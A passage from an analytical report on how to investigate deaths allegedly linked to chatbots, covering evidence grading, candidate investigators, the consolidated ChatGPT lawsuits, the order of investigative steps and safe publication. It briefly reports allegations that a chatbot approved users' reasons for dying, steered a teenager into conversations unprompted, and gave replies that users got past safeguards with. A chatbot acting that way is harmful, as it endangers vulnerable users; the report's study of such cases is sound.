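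| Product version | App, exact model, memory and settings | ChatGPT with GPT-4o, exact version not given in the database |
| Causal grade | The grade, who assigned it and when | None so far |
| Last revision | The date, and what changed | To be updated when the court rules |

The evidence tier and the causal grade have to stay separate. If an inquest examined the whole log and found that the chatbot probably made no difference, the record would be tier 1 with a low causal grade. A family's account without a log might be entirely right, but it belongs in tier 4 until someone can check it. With the two recorded separately, researchers could exclude the weaker tiers and see whether a pattern remains.

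Editors are most likely to get the source independence field wrong, because it is seldom clear from an article where each fact came from. One workable rule is to trace each important claim to the first person or document that supplied it. If a newspaper, a lawsuit and a television interview all quote the same page of a chat log, they count as one source for that page.

Editors should strengthen a record's wording only when its evidence improves. Under this rule, the OECD's April 2026 summary would still have presented the claims about Raine as allegations, because only the amount of coverage had changed. If a court or coroner later rejects a claim, the record should stay in the database with its new grade, so that researchers can work out how often early reports of a chatbot's role turn out to be wrong.

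## Who should run the investigation, and in what order

No official is specifically responsible for determining a chatbot's role in a death, so an incident database may have no official finding to record. Police look for crimes, certifiers classify deaths, and lawyers gather evidence for their clients. An investigator who has a stake in the answer or sees only part of the evidence can easily produce a confident but wrong account.

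### The USS Iowa

After the 1989 explosion aboard the USS Iowa, the Navy ran the inquiry itself. It was responsible for the guns, the powder and the crew's training, so a deliberate act by one sailor was a less damaging explanation to the Navy than a fault in any of these. The inquiry accepted an FBI "equivocal death analysis" that blamed Clayton Hartwig, one of the dead.

Poythress and colleagues (1993), psychologists who reviewed the case, disputed both the method and the conclusion. According to Canter, they objected that the agents had used scientific terms for a process with little scientific method behind it, and had not separated their opinions from the facts. The agents conceded that "perceived utility and anecdotal evidence are mere proxies for validation", but argued that police work requires unequivocal opinions. They said they had reached a conclusive opinion in 42 of 45 such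 analyses (93 percent), although the technique is meant for deaths in which the evidence is unclear. The 14 experts who later reviewed the material on Hartwig all wanted to know more about him.

Physical tests undermined the FBI's opinion more than the psychologists' criticism did. Sandia National Laboratories, working for Congress's auditors, found that loading the powder too fast could have set it off, and the Navy then ignited powder this way in its own tests. In 1991 the Navy announced that it could not establish the cause, and apologised to Hartwig's family. Canter calls the explosion an accident, a stronger conclusion than the Navy's.

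Investigators of a chatbot-linked death have no such test, because no laboratory can show that a reply made no difference to the person who read it. An error in the first account may never be corrected, so the procedure has to guard against error from the start.

One safeguard is to test examiners on cases whose explanation is already known, without telling them the answer. Canter describes a proposal by James Ogloff and Randy Otto to do this. No such set of cases exists for chatbots, but an examiner could receive several files with the manner of death removed, including some from heavy chatbot users who died of an unrelated illness. An examiner who blamed the chatbot for those deaths would be a poor choice for the real case.

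### The candidates

Five kinds of investigator could take on a chatbot-linked death now. A safety board, modelled on the bodies that investigate air accidents, would probably need new legislation.

| Investigator | Independence | Power to get records | Skills | Speed | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts hired by parties | Low: each works for one side | Strong, through discovery | Whatever the party pays for | Often years | Poor if the evidence is sealed |
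| Coroners and medical examiners | High | Varies by country and state | Medicine and law, seldom software | Days for first steps, sometimes years for an inquest | Good in England, mixed in the US |
| Fatality review teams | Fairly high, though members may be reviewing their own agencies | Good for local records, weak for company data | Broad | Months | Poor for individual cases |
| The company | None | Complete for the product, poor for the person's life | Software and safety engineering | Hours or days | Up to the company |
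| Academic teams | High, unless the company funds them | None | Interviewing, coding and statistics | Often years | Good for methods, with cases anonymised |
| A no-blame safety board | High | Whatever the law gave it | Could hire all of the above | Early facts in weeks, a full report in a year or more | Good |

### What lawsuits can compel and what they hide

Experts hired for a lawsuit can see more than any other outsider, because discovery lets their clients demand OpenAI's internal records and question its staff under oath. The *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* in San Francisco are the largest test of these powers so far. When plaintiffs' lawyers asked in November 2025 for one judge to hear eight suits, they predicted "terabytes" of data and numerous witnesses.

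The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists only five wrongful-death claims among those eight suits, over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Allan Brooks, the recruiter who believed he had made mathematical breakthroughs, is one of the living plaintiffs.

Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request for coordination on 3 February 2026, after four more suits had joined. According to the San Francisco Superior Court order, OpenAI supported coordination, while Adam Raine's parents and First County Bank, the executor for Suzanne Adams, opposed it. Murphy paused all 12 cases until a new judge took over. During the pause, nobody could ask the court to force the release of evidence, but the parties still had to discuss their existing disputes.

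Progress since then has been slow. In July 2026 there were about two dozen cases, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In early August, more than 11 months after the Raines sued, the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, a liaison lawyer and a steering committee of six (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*). On 1 December The San Francisco Focal put the total at 33 cases. By then, no ruling on cause or trial date seems to have appeared in news coverage, though the court's files may contain orders that reporters have not covered.

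Even the first trials may cover few of the deaths. Courts with many similar cases usually start by trying a handful of test cases, called *bellwethers*. The Los Angeles group of social media cases has about 3,000. Daily Journal's *Judge sets two new social media addiction trials for 2027* reports that eight cases in that group's newer pool will undergo further discovery before the parties recommend which should go to trial in August 2027. The judge wants expert reports before anyone ranks the eight. If Schulman takes the same approach, experts may reconstruct the lives of eight or ten people in detail while the other cases wait.

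Discovery could supply a comparison group that researchers have been unable to get. The order in the copyright case is a precedent. It covered 20 million whole logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). A judge in a death case could order a sample of conversations in which other users mentioned suicide, so that experts could see whether the person who died had received unusually bad replies. But a protective order like the one in the copyright case might prevent the experts from telling anyone outside the case how often ChatGPT answers suicidal users badly.

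The best argument for using the parties' experts is that the other side can cross-examine them. The main objection is that each side chooses whom the jury hears. Suppose the evidence is weak, and only 30 percent of competent experts would find that a chatbot probably contributed to a death. If the family's lawyers consult five experts, the chance that at least one will support the claim is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. The company would have even less trouble finding an expert who disagreed. The jury would then hear one expert on each side and might think experts were evenly split.

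Each side has also committed to an answer in advance, as the Raines and OpenAI have. In Stein-Erik Soelberg's case, the plaintiffs alone could commission two rival psychological autopsies of him. Different law firms represent his estate and his mother's, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Comparing the two experts' conclusions would be instructive if both became public.

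A settlement usually ends the search for a cause. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the first American wrongful-death suit against a chatbot company, filed in October 2024, so no jury decided whether Character.AI's chatbot had contributed to the death. A settlement is poor evidence of cause either way, because a company may pay to avoid the costs and publicity of a case it would have won, and a family may accept because they can't face a trial. The parties could preserve some of the evidence by agreeing, as part of the settlement, to deposit the chat log and both experts' reports with a neutral archive.

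Government lawsuits may not establish whether a chatbot contributed to a death either. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". A state might win on that charge without showing that ChatGPT contributed to any particular death. The eight complaints also share lawyers and long identical passages, so they contain less independent evidence than their number suggests.

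### Officials, researchers and the company

Coroners and medical examiners are the natural choice to investigate first. They hear about the death within days, they have no stake in a lawsuit, and families expect to talk to them. An English coroner can also commission an independent expert and give a conclusion in public, as Andrew Walker did at Molly Russell's inquest. American coroners and medical examiners often have no reason to go further once they have settled the cause and manner of death, and even those who wanted to would struggle to get the chats from OpenAI without a warrant. Few coroners in either country are likely to have staff who could tell one version of GPT-4o from another.

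A fatality review team brings together agencies that knew the person, such as schools, hospitals and the police, to look for ways to prevent similar deaths. American states commonly protect these meetings from subpoenas, so a doctor can admit to missing a warning without giving a plaintiff evidence. This secrecy is also the main drawback, because the family may never learn what the team concluded, and neither they nor the company can challenge it. Many teams also review only certain groups, such as children, so they would not have considered Sophie Rottenberg or Bowen Wan.

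University researchers know how to interview bereaved people and how to measure whether two coders agree. They can also use the same method for every death they study, which lawyers have no reason to do. But they can't compel anyone to give them records, so they depend on volunteers, who may not be typical. Ethics approval can take months, and by then the company may have erased any chats the person deleted.

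OpenAI could investigate faster than any of them. It has the exact model, the hidden instructions and the safety flags, and it can check whether other users received similar replies that week. If the fault is still active, a quick internal review could protect people long before a coroner opens an inquest. But OpenAI is also the likely defendant. Its staff may hesitate to write down anything a plaintiff could obtain, and the company decides what to publish. A company should carry out its own urgent safety review and leave the finding on the death to someone else.

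### A no-blame safety board

Under international rules, the sole purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, and blame is left to the courts. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board lets manufacturers contribute technical staff, who know the aircraft best, but it excludes lawyers and insurers and writes the analysis itself. Federal law bars the use of the board's report as evidence in a suit for damages. Under similar rules, a chatbot company could tell a board that an update had gone wrong without helping a plaintiff prove it. England already has a body of this kind for health care, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body.

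The main difficulty is the number of deaths. Airliners seldom crash, so a board can investigate every crash, but tens of thousands of ChatGPT users may die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT has no effect on their risk. A chatbot board could investigate perhaps a few dozen deaths. It should draw most of them at random from deaths in which the person had discussed suicide with a chatbot, because choosing cases from the news would repeat the bias of the incident databases. Some families would also resent an inquiry that assigned no blame, and they would still need the courts.

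Until a board exists, the best arrangement in England is for a coroner to bring in an academic team. In the California cases, Judge Schulman could do something similar by appointing an expert for each bellwether death. Section 730 of the state's Evidence Code allows a court to appoint its own expert to investigate and report. The parties would still call their own experts, but the jury would also hear from someone neither side had chosen.

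### The order of the work

An investigator can spoil the evidence by doing the right things in the wrong order. Once a mother has read the chat log, she can't give the interview she would have given before. A coder who hears her account before coding the log can't forget it while doing that work.

| Step | Reason for doing it at this point | Who could do it under present powers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve the data | Deleted chats may disappear within 30 days | In the US, a family with account access or an official who asks OpenAI. In the UK, a coroner working through Ofcom if the person was a child |
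| 2. Register the questions | Nobody has yet seen a striking passage that might influence the choice | Any investigator. An English coroner can set the scope at a pre-inquest hearing |
| 3. Interview informants | They have not yet read the log | A coroner's staff, or researchers with the informants' consent |
| 4. Code the log separately and blind | Coders who know the family's account will look for support for it | Researchers with lawful access to the log, or experts working under a court order |
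| 5. Merge the timelines | Both sets of dates are now fixed, so neither can influence the other | A coroner's expert, or one appointed by a court |
| 6. Test rival explanations | The order of events may already rule some out | The same expert |
| 7. Grade the finding | The investigator has considered the alternatives | Any investigator can offer a grade, but only a court or coroner can make it official |
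| 8. Invite replies | Errors are still easy to correct | Whoever wrote the draft, within any court restrictions |
| 9. Publish safely | The family and the company have had their say | A coroner or research team, or the parties for anything not sealed |

A neutral custodian has to obtain a copy of the chat log before OpenAI's 180-day preservation limit runs out. A family with the person's laptop could open the log long before the usual two-month wait for an interview is over. A short first interview within a few weeks, followed by a longer one later, is a reasonable compromise if the relatives feel able to do it.

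The investigator registers the questions by writing and dating a document before anyone reads the messages. It sets out what the inquiry will try to establish, how coders will label the replies and what evidence would count against the chatbot having contributed. For example, if the person had a settled plan before the first conversation, the grade would normally be no higher than "unlikely". Without this document, someone searching a log as long as Bowen Wan's could find passages to support almost any theory. The document may be too private to publish, but the investigator can publish its hash so that others can later check that nobody has rewritten it.

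Keeping the interviewers and coders apart also means that the interviewers may miss a friend who is named in the log but unknown to the family. The custodian can give them the friend's name without the messages. The custodian also needs permission to break the separation in an emergency, for example if a message suggests that another teenager is in danger.

Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family of Mathias Habib, the Lebanese 15-year-old who died, alleges that ChatGPT led him into the philosophical conversations unprompted. It also says that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. Even if the police were right, ruling out those rival explanations would not show that the chatbot was responsible. The police may also have been wrong, since people who hide their distress from their families may leave little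 evidence of it.

Two details reported by The San Francisco Focal would help more. The family alleges that the conversations changed after Mathias mentioned a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius, so he may have taken some of the ideas from the book. He also wrote a line about the suffering of the "flourishing mind" on the back of a painting. If he wrote it before the sessions in which ChatGPT discussed flourishing, he already had the idea. If he wrote it afterwards in wording close to the chatbot's, the family's account becomes more likely, but that wouldn't show whether the idea led to his death. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service is irrelevant to where he got the idea.

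The family and the company should receive the same draft on the same day. Air accident rules allow 60 days for comments, which would be sensible here too. A sister might notice that the investigator has misread a private joke, and an engineer might notice that the draft names the wrong model version. The investigator should publish both sets of comments with the report and list every change made in response, so that readers can judge whether pressure from either side softened the finding.

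### Publishing without encouraging imitation

Publishing an investigation can put other people at risk of suicide. A 2020 meta-analysis in *The BMJ* by Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that suicides rose by about 13 percent in the weeks after media reports of a celebrity's suicide. When the reports named the method, suicides by that method rose by about 30 percent. It found no clear effect from general reporting on suicide. Few of the people in chatbot cases were famous, so one careful report probably carries less risk. But readers who confide in a chatbot may identify strongly with the person who died.

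The World Health Organization advises journalists to leave out the method, the location and the contents of any suicide note, and to tell readers where to get help. It also warns against presenting suicide as having a single cause. An investigator who writes that a chatbot "probably contributed", together with depression and a lost job, follows that advice and describes the evidence more accurately than a headline that blames ChatGPT alone.

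Chat logs make this advice harder to follow, because the chatbot's worst reply may describe a method or make death sound peaceful. The public report can give the reply's date and code, such as "approved of the user's reasons for dying", without quoting it. It should also leave out any wording that got the user past a safeguard, because someone else could copy it. Security researchers often tell a company about a flaw privately and publish the details after a deadline. Investigators could report a failed safeguard the same way, but should not publish the exact wording even after the deadline.

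Leaving out too much would protect the company from criticism and make the finding impossible to check. A coroner or court should therefore have a full version with every disputed message, and independent researchers should be able to apply to read it under supervision. The public version can still include how many replies received each code, how often the coders agreed, the grade, and the evidence that might change it.

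The family should know the publication date in advance, and the date should avoid painful anniversaries, as the interview dates do. The report can also include, with permission, an account from someone who became suicidal after similar conversations with a chatbot and recovered. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found in an earlier Austrian study that suicides tended to fall after newspapers carried stories of people who had considered suicide and found another way to cope.
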